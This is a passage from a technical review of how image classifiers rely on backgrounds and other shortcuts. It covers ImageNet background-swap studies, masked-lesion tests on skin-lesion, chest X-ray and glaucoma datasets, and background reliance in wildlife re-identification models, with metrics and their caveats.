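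To estimate this leakage, Xiao and colleagues used background-only images to test networks that could not have learned from backgrounds. A network trained on objects against black scored about 23%, and one trained on objects with random backgrounds scored about 15%. They conclude that box size leaks a small amount of information, and suggest that the second network was worse at estimating an object's size against a real background.

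The 23% could overestimate the leakage. GrabCut must have left some background around objects in the training images, and the network could have learned from it. But the check could also miss much of the leakage, because neither network was trained on background-only images, where learning to use the boxes would help. Rong and colleagues found with CIFAR-10 that a network trained only on masks can learn a great deal from them. The equivalent check here would be to train a network on empty boxes with no photograph around them.

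Ordinary networks can also use the shape of a hole, as Balasubramanian and Feizi's results suggest too. The ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set classified 55.8% of the images with object-shaped holes correctly, compared with 34.0% of those with black boxes. (The paper's text gives this difference as about 13 points, but the figures in its table differ by 22.)

### The background gap

The mixed images keep the object visible, so they come closer to measuring reliance. Xiao and colleagues define

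background gap = A(Mixed-Same) − A(Mixed-Rand),

where A is accuracy. The table shows all the networks for which they report it.

| Network | Original | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on ImageNet** | | | | | |
| MobileNet-v3 | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 95.6% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
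| Wide ResNet-50x2 | 95.8% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | 96.8% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
| **Trained on nine classes** | | | | | |
| AlexNet | 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 95.7% | 43.6% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50x2 | 97.2% | 45.1% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |
| VGG16-BN | 97.6% | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

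Comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same, rather than with the complete photographs, should largely cancel out the damage done by swapping backgrounds. In both sets, some objects have rough edges or missing parts, and all of them sit on an unfamiliar tiled background. The accuracy of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 falls by 19.9 points, from 96.2% on complete photographs to 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, where the new backgrounds are random. It falls by 13.9 points even on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the same class, so the difference between the two sets is 6.0 points.

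The gap could still understate the models' reliance on backgrounds. The classes are so broad that a background from the same class can be quite wrong for the object, such as a desert behind a duck. Some of the 13.9 points may therefore reflect real reliance on a suitable background.

The random backgrounds also include matching ones. If the experimenters draw the nine classes equally often, one background in nine comes from the object's own class. With an accuracy of s on matching backgrounds and m on all others,

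gap = s − (s/9 + 8m/9) = 8/9 × (s − m).

AlexNet's gap of 22.0 points therefore corresponds to a difference of 24.8 points between matching and non-matching backgrounds.

A ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Rand images, whose backgrounds are unrelated to the label, should show almost no gap, and it scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. On complete photographs it scored only 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on an equal number of unedited images. Some of that loss may come from not using helpful information in the background, and some from training on damaged images.

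Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why the ImageNet-trained networks had smaller gaps. Dividing the nine classes into 144, which might force a network to rely on the object to tell similar classes apart, shrank the gap by only 2.3 points. Using more photographs of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

### Worst-case backgrounds and images that need their background

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This figure is the share of objects for which a misleading background exists, which matters if someone can choose the background to cause an error. It can be high even when the classifier's error rate is low. If each background independently had a 1% chance of misleading the classifier about a given object, the chance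 of finding at least one misleading background among 300 would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%.

Some individual backgrounds, however, caused many errors. With the worst insect background, a ResNet-50 classified 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

For a network trained on the smaller nine-class set, about 35% of images "require" their background, meaning that the network classified them correctly as complete photographs but incorrectly on a random background. This network scored 86.0% on complete photographs and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand.

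The figure probably overstates how often the network needs the background, because it doesn't allow for errors caused by editing the images. The same network's accuracy had already fallen to 73.8% with backgrounds from the same class. The count also combines images where the network needed the original background with images where the new one misled it. Model C in the water bird example fails only when the background is misleading, but Xiao and colleagues would count a bird it misclassified as requiring its background.

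### Backgrounds and more accurate networks

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on backgrounds alone but lost less accuracy when the background changed. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in 32 ImageNet-trained networks, using photographs in which the object covered 5% to 70% of the image.

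When they covered the object with white, accuracy ranged from 0.9% for ResNet-18 to 5.9% for a ResNeXt-101, the most accurate network for which they list figures. When they kept the object and replaced the background with white or a texture, accuracy fell for every network, but less for the stronger ones. These trends are compatible because a network can get better at recognising backgrounds and still depend on them less if it gets even better at recognising objects.

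How far accuracy fell depended on the replacement background. On VOC12, another collection of photographs, it fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textures. Neither replacement is a natural scene, and Sehwag and colleagues ran no equivalent of same-class swaps, so these drops can't be attributed entirely to the loss of the original background.

### Cropping changes more than the background

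Cropping a photograph tightly around the object avoids holes and pasted edges, but it also changes the object's scale. Suppose a bird is 100 pixels wide in a photograph of 200 × 200 pixels, and the network enlarges every image to 224 × 224. The bird becomes 112 pixels wide if the photograph is left whole. If the photograph is cropped tightly, the bird becomes 224 pixels wide and covers four times the area.

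Zhu and colleagues trained a network on complete photographs, and its accuracy fell from 58.2% on such photographs to 50.7% on tight crops. A network trained on crops reached 60.8% on them, so the crops contained enough information for higher accuracy. The first network may have done worse because it relied on the background or because its training photographs rarely showed objects at that size, and the experiment doesn't show which.

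A rectangular crop doesn't remove all of the background. A circular object, for example, fills only 79% of its bounding box (π/4). In *How Far Is Too Far?*, a study of mismatched backgrounds by Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), objects filled just over half of their boxes on average. A classifier that succeeds on tight crops may therefore still be using grass or water in the corners.

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much framing matters. Each photograph was resized to 36 scales and cropped at nine positions, giving 324 versions. A ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly with the standard crop. For 96.8% of the photographs, it classified at least one of the 324 versions correctly.

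This is a best case, because choosing the right version requires knowing the answer. With 324 attempts, random guessing would also produce at least one correct answer for 28% of the photographs (1 − 0.999³²⁴). The result still shows that many errors depend on framing. But a successful crop may have removed a distracting background, enlarged the object or cut out a second object, so the 21-point improvement does not measure background reliance.

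The same ambiguity affects ImageNet-A, a harder test set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Enlarging the photographs and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.6%. Zooming in on the centre helped all the ImageNet-trained networks that Taesiri and colleagues tested, but not CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They report that CLIP has difficulty with tightly cropped objects and does better with some background. A drop in CLIP's accuracy after cropping could therefore mean either that it used the background as evidence or that it is not used to close-ups.

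### Object size and position

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied the background separately from the object's size and position. They cut the marked boxes out of ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps by inpainting. They resized each box to one of three sizes and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner of an inpainted background, either the object's own or one from another class.

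The images measure 224 × 224 pixels, so the three sizes cover 1/16, 9/64 and 1/4 of the image. The table shows accuracy for centred objects, first on their own background and then, after the slash, on another background.

| Object size in pixels | ConvNeXt-Base | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer pretrained with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 59.6 / 20.2% | 45.8 / 11.8% | 44.8 / 7.2% |
| 84 × 84 | 74.4 / 50.8% | 62.2 / 23.4% | 63.7 / 28.6% |
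| 112 × 112 | 79.8 / 67.4% | 72.4 / 55.9% | 71.3 / 46.4% |

Changing the background lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 39 percentage points with the smallest objects and by 12 with the largest. Position usually mattered less than size. Moving the largest objects to the corner of an unrelated background lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy from 67.4% to 60.9% but hardly affected ResNet-50's. A single figure for a model's reliance on backgrounds can therefore be misleading if the size of the objects isn't reported.

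These differences aren't comparable with the background gap in ImageNet-9. A box pasted onto its own background matches the surrounding light and texture, while one pasted onto another scene has an obvious border. Fatima and colleagues didn't test backgrounds from other photographs of the same class, so some of the 39 points may come from the border. The boxes also contain some of their original background, which could help the network on an unrelated scene.

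They repeated the test with objects cut out along their outlines, and accuracy was lower in nearly every case. They blame inaccurate masks, especially for small, thin objects such as insects. Losing the background in the corners of the bounding box could also lower accuracy.

In the 2020 studies, models that were more accurate on ordinary photographs tended to rely less on backgrounds, but there are exceptions. Training a ResNet-50 with more varied image alterations raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%. For large objects in the corner of the image, its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.2% on their own backgrounds but fell from 46.6% to 36.4% on other backgrounds.

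Training on the edited images helped much more. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images with every combination of object size, position and background, it correctly classified 54.6% of the smallest central objects on other backgrounds and 62.3% on their original backgrounds. The network may have learned to rely less on the background, but it may also have learned to look for a pasted box.

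### Distance between object and scene

ImageNet-9 classifies a background only as matching the object or not, although a duck looks less out of place in a field than in a kitchen. Bersch and colleagues therefore measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They pasted cut-out objects onto 260 inpainted scenes to make 953,862 images, and tested 35 networks.

To measure distance, they used the list of weights that a classifier's last layer holds for each class. For classes i and j with weight lists uᵢ and uⱼ, the distance is

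Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖).

The distance between two lists is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged rescaled distances from ten classifiers. For each scene, they ranked all the classes by their distance from the class of the object originally in the scene.

They also tested objects and scenes separately. Accuracy for objects on plain black, plain white or random noise was about 12–16 percentage points lower than for the original photographs. It differed little between the three backgrounds, so the drop doesn't depend on one particular fill colour. However, none of the three is a natural scene, so the unfamiliar backgrounds could still explain part of the drop.

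Bersch and colleagues found that six representative networks averaged 13.3% accuracy on scenes with the objects removed by inpainting, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. Sehwag and colleagues had found 0.9–5.9% when they covered objects with white patches. The newer study used different photographs and some stronger networks, and inpainting leaves no white patch that could affect the predictions. Inpainting can also restore traces of the object, although Bersch and colleagues supervised the process and kept only scenes that passed a visual check.

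When objects were pasted onto scenes, accuracy was 9–19 points lower for the 25 most distant ranks than for the 25 closest, depending on the network, with an average drop of 14.5 points. Both groups use pasted objects, so most of the effect of editing damage should cancel out, as it does in the background gap.

The experimenters chose the objects' sizes and positions without regard to distance, then checked whether other differences could explain the decline. After they adjusted for size, position and how easy each scene and object was, 9.9 points of the 14.5-point decline remained. In a separate sample, adjusting for the visibility of the pasted edges hardly changed the result. The experimenters acknowledge that they can't fully separate an unrelated scene from one that merely looks wrong with the object, for example because the lighting differs.

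Using classifiers to measure distance and then testing classifiers could make the result circular. Eight of the ten networks that defined the distance were also among the 35 tested, but the decline was still 13.3 points for networks from unrelated families. The decline also appeared with distances from three networks that had first learned from images without labels, although these distances still required a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels.

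The steady decline in accuracy disappeared under other definitions of distance. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance by how similar the photographs of two classes looked, accuracy first fell and then rose, ending about 2 points above its starting value. A measure based on WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, also gave a U-shaped curve. The steady decline is therefore specific to distance based on how classifiers separate classes, and does not appear with every reasonable measure of how unrelated an object and a scene are.

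Even with the original measure, accuracy falls with distance only on average, and for 76 of the 260 scenes it tended to rise. Nature scenes mostly made distant objects harder to recognise, while roads, rooms and other human surroundings more often had the opposite effect. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they haven't tested this.

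They also looked inside a vision transformer at some of its errors. When many of the patches still pointed to the correct object, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes 98.7% of the time. In these cases, an unrelated background seems to have outweighed the evidence for the object without erasing it.

Both recent studies show that models newer than the networks of 2020 still rely on backgrounds. But they tested only image classifiers and models based on CLIP, so their figures may not apply to the large multimodal models that now answer questions about photographs.

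## Audits of medical and wildlife datasets with the subject masked out

If a classifier can still recognise skin cancer when a black box covers the lesion, it must be getting information from somewhere else. Several research groups have tested medical and wildlife images this way, hiding the part that an expert would examine and measuring how well a network still classifies the image. In these fields, a shortcut could lead to a missed cancer or a wrong estimate of the size of an animal population. The scores are often surprisingly high, but reliance on the background is only one of several possible reasons.

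### Skin lesions behind a black box

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) took 2,594 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin) from the ISIC Archive, which has many contributors, and 872 from the Atlas, which was made for teaching dermatologists. They trained an Inception-v4 network to separate melanomas from benign lesions under four conditions, each hiding more than the one before.

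The scores are AUCs, the same measure as the AUROC in the watermark experiments, so random guessing scores 50%. The follow-up study, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), lists them as follows.

| Image | Cues that remain | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Lesion blacked out along its outline | Shape, size and position of the lesion, surrounding skin, artefacts such as rulers | 77.3% | 72.3% |
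| Black box around the lesion | Approximate size and position, surrounding skin, artefacts | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Black box covering about 70% of the image | Position, outer skin, artefacts | 71.1% | 71.5% |

The largest box is a square of at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image. It is centred on the lesion, so it still shows roughly where the lesion was, and it covers less than 70% of the image if part of it falls outside. Lesions too big for the square keep their larger boxes, so even this condition reveals something about lesion size, and melanomas tend to be bigger than benign lesions.

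Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same kind of image, so it could adapt to the black areas and also learn from them. They also trained a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 50%, which is chance level. The scores above 70% therefore came from something in the images.

They point out that these scores exceed the 67% that 157 German dermatologists achieved in an earlier study. But the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and hadn't trained on these collections. The choice of images matters a great deal, since a simple checklist of visible features reached 91.7% on the Atlas, probably because many of its cases were chosen as clear teaching examples. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious of the networks' scores, but it doesn't show that a network diagnoses better from images with the lesion masked out than a dermatologist who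 can see the lesion.

A network trained on ISIC images with the largest box masking the lesion did just as well on the Atlas, so what it had learned was not specific to ISIC. The two collections may share the same bias, or the skin outside the box may contain a real sign of disease. Bissoto and colleagues think a real sign is unlikely because the usual diagnostic rules don't use that part of the image.

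They also gave the networks maps showing where a lesion has the patterns that dermatologists look for. Adding these maps to complete images didn't improve the results, and networks given only the patterns did worse than networks given only the skin around the lesion. The maps were not very detailed, though, so this is weak evidence that the networks couldn't have used the patterns.

### Measuring what the black shapes reveal

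In the follow-up study, Bissoto and colleagues replaced the background of every image with the average of all the training images. This helps separate the effect of the black shapes from that of the skin around them. If the lesion is hidden as well, only the black shape should differ between images, so the score measures mask leakage almost directly.

| ISIC image | Real background | Average background |
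|---|---|---|
| Complete lesion | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Lesion blacked out along its outline | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Black box around the lesion | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Black box covering about 70% of the image | 71.1% | 59.8% |

With only a black silhouette of the lesion on an average background, the network reached an AUC of 72.7%, compared with 77.3% with the real skin in the original experiment. The original score is therefore a poor measure of how much the network needed the skin. Some of the information in the silhouette is medically relevant, since dermatologists look for irregular borders. Apparent size is less reliable because, as Bissoto and colleagues note, no guidelines keep the scale of the images comparable, so a small lesion can look large in a close-up.

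With the largest box, replacing the background lowered the AUC from 71.1% to 59.8%, so the outer part of the image must have contributed a good deal. The remaining 59.8% presumably comes from the box's position and from the few boxes that had to be larger. AUCs aren't additive, so these differences can't be converted into exact shares for the shape and the skin.

### The search for the responsible artefacts

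To look for specific shortcuts, Bissoto and colleagues then went through both collections by hand and recorded seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, the edges of the gel used in the examination, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and coloured patches. Networks could detect these artefacts even when 90% of each ISIC image was covered, with AUCs from 71.3% for gel bubbles to 97.9% for patches.

However, each artefact was only modestly correlated with the diagnosis. The classifiers may have combined many weak clues, but Bissoto and colleagues think the main cause is more likely to be subtle differences in equipment or procedure that a network can detect and people can't. Saliency maps didn't resolve the question. The researchers report that Guided Backpropagation failed on their complex network and that Grad-CAM's maps were too coarse.

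They also tried to make a network ignore the seven artefacts with Learning Not To Learn. This method adds an output trained to detect each artefact, and adjusts the shared layers in the opposite direction to make detection harder. To test this, they built "trap sets" in which the artefacts point to one diagnosis during training and the other during testing, so a network that relies on them will do badly. The table shows the AUCs for ResNet-18.

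| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic images | Atlas, clinical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7% | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| Average background | 62.4% | 70.5% | Not tested |
| Learning Not To Learn | 51.4% | 76.0% | 68.2% |

The unchanged network did worse than guessing on the trap test because the artefacts misled it. Learning Not To Learn only raised its score to about 50%. Replacing the background worked better on this test, but it can't remove hair, bubbles or rulers that lie across the lesion. With a larger network, ResNet-152, Learning Not To Learn reached 70.1% on the clinical photographs, compared with 63.4% for an unchanged Inception-v4. The two networks have different designs, so the method may not account for the whole difference. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that such methods are not ready to solve the problem.

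### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Bissoto and colleagues tested each masked network mostly on images with the same mask, so their scores measure the signal in the remaining pixels, not how an ordinary network uses it. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested both. They made five versions of each X-ray, trained a DenseNet-121 on each version, and tested every network on all five:

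- the complete image
- the image with the lungs removed along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs removed
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

The study used 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and covered five conditions: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), pneumonia, a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion).

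When the training and test images had the same mask, the networks did well with every version. The AUC for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even the networks that saw only the area outside the rectangle had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition, and pneumonia had the lowest.

The networks trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs, for all five conditions. For atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia, their AUCs on the lung-only images were close to or below 0.5. They did much better when the whole rectangle around the lungs was visible, so they may have been using something near the lungs that the outline had excluded.

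Part of this difference could come from the masks. Lungs on a black background look less like a normal X-ray than an X-ray with the lungs removed does. Sourget and colleagues compared the lists of numbers that the network computes just before its answer. The lists for complete images had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the lists for images without lungs, but only 0.76 with those for cut-out lungs. The network may therefore have failed on cut-out lungs because of missingness bias, which Jain and colleagues found with blacked-out patches.

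### Other explanations for a high score

The shape of the mask could explain some of the good results on images with the lungs masked out. For example, fluid around a lung can hide part of it and might change the outline that the segmentation program draws. To see how much the area near the lungs mattered, Sourget and colleagues gradually enlarged the masks. For most conditions, the biggest drop in AUC came only after the masks covered most of the image, and for pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until nothing was visible. The precise outline is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, but an enlarged mask can still reveal the size and position of the lungs.

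The remaining pixels can also contain real signs of disease. Removing the lungs along their outline leaves the heart in place, and doctors diagnose cardiomegaly by looking for an enlarged heart. Effusion develops in the space around the lungs, so it may also be visible outside the mask. A network that detects either condition from these signs isn't taking a shortcut.

To check for this, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 X-rays, 15 of each version. The images without the lung region contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and he found only two. Both were in images with the lungs removed along their outline, and one was an enlarged heart. This suggests that the networks were using something a doctor would not recognise as a sign of disease. But the test was small and had a single reader, who had not practised on thousands of masked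 images as the networks had. He also found complete images difficult, partly because he didn't know from which direction the X-ray had been taken.

Patient traits are another possibility. If a disease is more common in older people, a network that can estimate age from the shoulders or spine has a useful clue. Sourget and colleagues trained a simple model on only the patient's year of birth, the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray. Without seeing any image, it reached these AUCs:

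| Condition | AUC from patient data alone |
|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.77 |
| Effusion | 0.72 |
| Atelectasis | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia | 0.60 |

An AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia without the lungs therefore looks less impressive next to this model's 0.60 than next to the 0.5 expected by chance. The networks still did better than the model for every condition, but an X-ray probably reveals more about who the patient is and how ill they are than the three facts the model used.

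Finally, the image may contain traces of the treatment or the scanner. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a saliency method that estimates each image region's contribution by covering different combinations of regions. For cardiomegaly, the maps highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart. People with heart disease often have pacemakers, but a pacemaker doesn't enlarge the heart. In images without lungs, the maps also highlighted areas at the edge of the image that had no obvious meaning. Scanner noise spread over the whole image would be even harder to find this way, because there is no particular place for a map to highlight.

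Traces of this kind should be less useful in images from another hospital, so Sourget and colleagues tested all the networks on complete images from an American collection, ChestX-ray14. Networks trained without the lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, as expected if they had learned shortcuts specific to PadChest. But networks trained on only the lungs also did badly, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.67. Neither group had been trained on complete X-rays, so the drop may come as much from the change from masked to complete images as from the change of hospital. Networks trained on complete images had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72, also well below their results on PadChest.

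### A reassuring result with a hidden problem

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu dataset. The task was to detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose by examining the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The table shows the AUCs of networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Visible part of the image | AUC |
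|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.68 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything outside a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |

The network does well with the disc and little better than guessing without it, as a network without a shortcut would. But the best score comes from the cut-out disc, which reveals the disc's exact size. Doctors look at how much of the disc its central cup fills, and disc size alone doesn't indicate glaucoma.

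To test whether the size of the cut-out mattered, the researchers enlarged it only for patients with glaucoma. For the network trained on cut-out discs, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0, meaning every glaucoma image scored higher than every healthy one. The network evidently treats a large cut-out as a sign of glaucoma, but enlarging the cut-out also reveals some tissue around the disc, so size may not be the only cause.

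SHAP highlighted the disc, the relevant region, but as with the blurred backgrounds, the map couldn't show which property of the disc the network used. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could perform worse for groups that are rare in the training data.

### Adding a disease instead of hiding an organ

Editing an image can avoid the hole that masking leaves. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes a real chest X-ray and a short description, such as "pneumonia", and produces a version of the X-ray with that finding added. The program combines two existing image generators and needed no further training. If adding one disease raises a network's score for an unrelated disease, the network may be using the first as a shortcut for the second. This kind of shortcut differs from those in the background experiments because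 the real sign and the misleading one can both be in the lungs.

The test works only if the program adds the requested finding and nothing else. Two readers examined 800 edited images, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays, and judged 93% of them realistic. Six findings appeared in 89–99% of the images that were supposed to contain them. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared less reliably, and Cooke and colleagues dropped them. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the edited images seem more realistic than they are.

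The larger problem is that the program often enlarged the heart when it was only meant to add a different finding. When it added fluid in the lungs (oedema), 92% of the images also showed an enlarged heart, which is medically plausible because heart failure can cause both. But the heart was also enlarged in 35–50% of the images for each of the other findings. A good network should give images with an enlarged heart a higher cardiomegaly score, so a rise in that score after pneumonia is added, for example, doesn't by itself prove that the network uses a shortcut.

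Cooke and colleagues tested four published networks. To make the networks' scores comparable, they converted each score to a percentile of that network's scores for a whole collection of X-rays. Adding a finding changed all four networks' predictions for other findings. The network Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. An increase in every score is much harder to explain by an accidentally enlarged heart, especially for findings such as a hernia.

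The edited images may also contain traces of the generator that human readers can't see. Running each X-ray through the same program without adding a disease would be a useful control. If the scores still rose, the editing would be the cause.

The researchers also trained a new network on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. Compared with a published network trained on X-rays from the same American collection, it had higher AUCs for all six findings on that collection, by 0.03 to 0.19. On PadChest, its AUCs were higher for five findings, by 0.01 to 0.11, and 0.01 lower for lung masses. Most of the old shortcuts became weaker, but a new one appeared. Because the program added one disease at a time, the network tended to underestimate the other diseases when one was present.

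### Recognising a jaguar by its surroundings

Wildlife researchers use networks to recognise individual animals, which lets them estimate how many there are and how they move. The network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, then ranks the photographs by how similar their lists are to that of a new photograph, the query. If the same jaguar was photographed several times in one place, a network could match the pictures by their vegetation.

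Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, tested for reliance on backgrounds with a test set of 371 photographs from the Brazilian Pantanal. They used a segmentation program, SAM 3, to separate each jaguar from its background and measured retrieval with mean average precision (mAP). For each correct photograph in a query's ranking, they calculated the share of photographs up to and including it that are correct. The query's average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only two correct photographs rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The researchers averaged these values for each jaguar and then across jaguars, so animals with many photographs don't dominate the result.

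They removed the jaguar in two ways. The simpler one blacks out its pixels, which leaves a silhouette hole that shows the animal's pose and how the photographer framed it. The other uses an image generator, FLUX.1-Fill, to replace the jaguar with plausible background. Their main measure uses the second version:

BG/FG = mAP(inpainted background) / mAP(jaguar alone).

They calculate a second ratio, BG+Sil/FG, from the images with holes. Both ratios have the same denominator, so their difference is

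[mAP − mAP(inpainted background)] / mAP(jaguar alone).

Suppose a network scores 0.15 with the holes, 0.12 with the inpainted backgrounds and 0.24 with the jaguar alone. Dividing the first two scores by the third gives ratios of 0.625 and 0.5, and the difference of 0.125 is the apparent effect of the silhouettes. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues therefore treat the first ratio, BG+Sil/FG, as a measure of background and silhouette together. The difference is an imperfect measure of leakage because a black hole can also disrupt the network's predictions and hide some of the leakage, and the generator may leave a faint trace of the jaguar's outline or invent vegetation that makes different places look alike.

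The table shows BG/FG for some of the 16 models they tested, none of which they had trained on these jaguars.

| Model | mAP on complete images | BG/FG |
|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.297 | 0.52 |
| HotSpotter with VLAD | 0.288 | 0.54 |
| MiewID-MSv3 | 0.303 | 0.59 |
| DINOv3 (vision transformer) | 0.298 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.218 | 0.90 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 0.210 | 1.00 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.200 | 1.03 |
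| meFeM-B | 0.186 | 1.12 |
| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 1.17 |

The last three models retrieved jaguars better from the inpainted background than from the jaguar itself. The near-duplicate filter, which the researchers applied before splitting the data, may have contributed to this because it compared only the cut-out jaguars. If a jaguar turned its head between two pictures, both could have stayed in the dataset with almost the same background.

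### Why a high ratio can mean poor recognition

The ratio rises if a model gets either better at matching backgrounds or worse at recognising jaguars. Suppose two models both score 0.12 on the inpainted backgrounds. If one scores 0.24 on the cut-out jaguars and the other 0.12, their ratios are 0.5 and 1.0, although they match backgrounds equally well. A model that ranked all photographs at random would also have a ratio of about 1, because both of its scores would be at chance level.

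The results fit this pattern. All seven models with an mAP below 0.22 on complete images have ratios of at least 0.90, while the five best models have ratios of 0.77 or less. MiewID-MSv2 and EfficientNetV2-M have the same basic design, but only MiewID-MSv2 was trained to recognise individual animals, and its ratio is half as large. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues take this as a sign that training on wildlife reduces reliance on context. It could equally mean that MiewID-MSv2 learned to recognise coat patterns and still matches backgrounds as well as it did before that training. The two separate mAPs, which they also chart, are more informative than the ratio.

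A low ratio doesn't guarantee that a model distinguishes coat patterns correctly either. A jaguar's left and right sides have different patterns, so a mirror image of its left side shows a pattern the animal doesn't have. The model EVA-02 has a fairly low ratio of 0.66, but it gives a cut-out jaguar and its mirror image a similarity of 0.997, where 1 would mean that it doesn't distinguish them at all. Across 15 models, this problem showed no clear relation to reliance on the background.

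### Counterfactual Foreground Retrieval

In *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026) developed a similar test and prepared masks for 34 datasets, from cattle to whales. They generated the masks with SAM 3 and compared 400 of them with hand-drawn ones. The median overlap (the area both masks cover divided by the area at least one covers) was 98.2%.

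The Counterfactual Foreground Retrieval (CFR) test runs the same retrieval task on different versions of the images. One version shows only the animal. The shortcut version keeps the background but replaces the animal with a plain colour. A silhouette version shows only the animal's shape in one colour on a plain background. For each version T, R(T) is the share of queries for which the top-ranked photograph shows the right individual.

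Chance level differs between datasets. If a query has P correct photographs among G candidates, a random ranking puts a correct one first with probability P/G. Averaging this over all queries gives R(random), and the signal in version T is

S(T) = max(0, R(T) − R(random)).

The CFR score is the lower of the signals for the complete image and the animal alone, divided by the highest signal possible:

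CFR = min(S(full), S(foreground)) / (1 − R(random)).

A second number, the shortcut signal indicator (SSI), compares the shortcut version with the complete image:

SSI = min(1, S(shortcut) / S(full)).

For species that people recognise by surface patterns, S(shortcut) is the larger of the signals from the shortcut and silhouette versions. For species that people recognise by outline, it is the signal from the shortcut version alone.

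DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, retrieves the right Saimaa ringed seal more often from photographs with the seal masked out than from cut-outs of the seal alone. It succeeds for 46.6% of the complete images, 24.4% of the cut-outs and 39.1% of the masked photographs (the shortcut images), where chance is 0.7%. Subtracting chance leaves signals of 45.9, 23.7 and 38.4 percentage points. SSI is therefore 38.4/45.9, or about 0.84, and CFR is 23.7/99.3, or about 24%.

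The table applies the same formulas to DINOv3's results on other datasets.

| Dataset | Chance | Complete image | Animal alone | Shortcut | CFR | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saimaa seals | 0.7% | 46.6% | 24.4% | 39.1% | 24% | 0.84 |
| CzechLynx | 1.9% | 68.1% | 55.7% | 56.6% | 55% | 0.83 |
| BrownBearHeads | 1.6% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 72.4% | 99% | 0.73 |
| SeaTurtleID2022 | 0.5% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 18.8% | 57% | 0.31 |
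| StripeSpotter | 3.0% | 82.1% | 81.6% | 3.2% | 81% | 0.00 |

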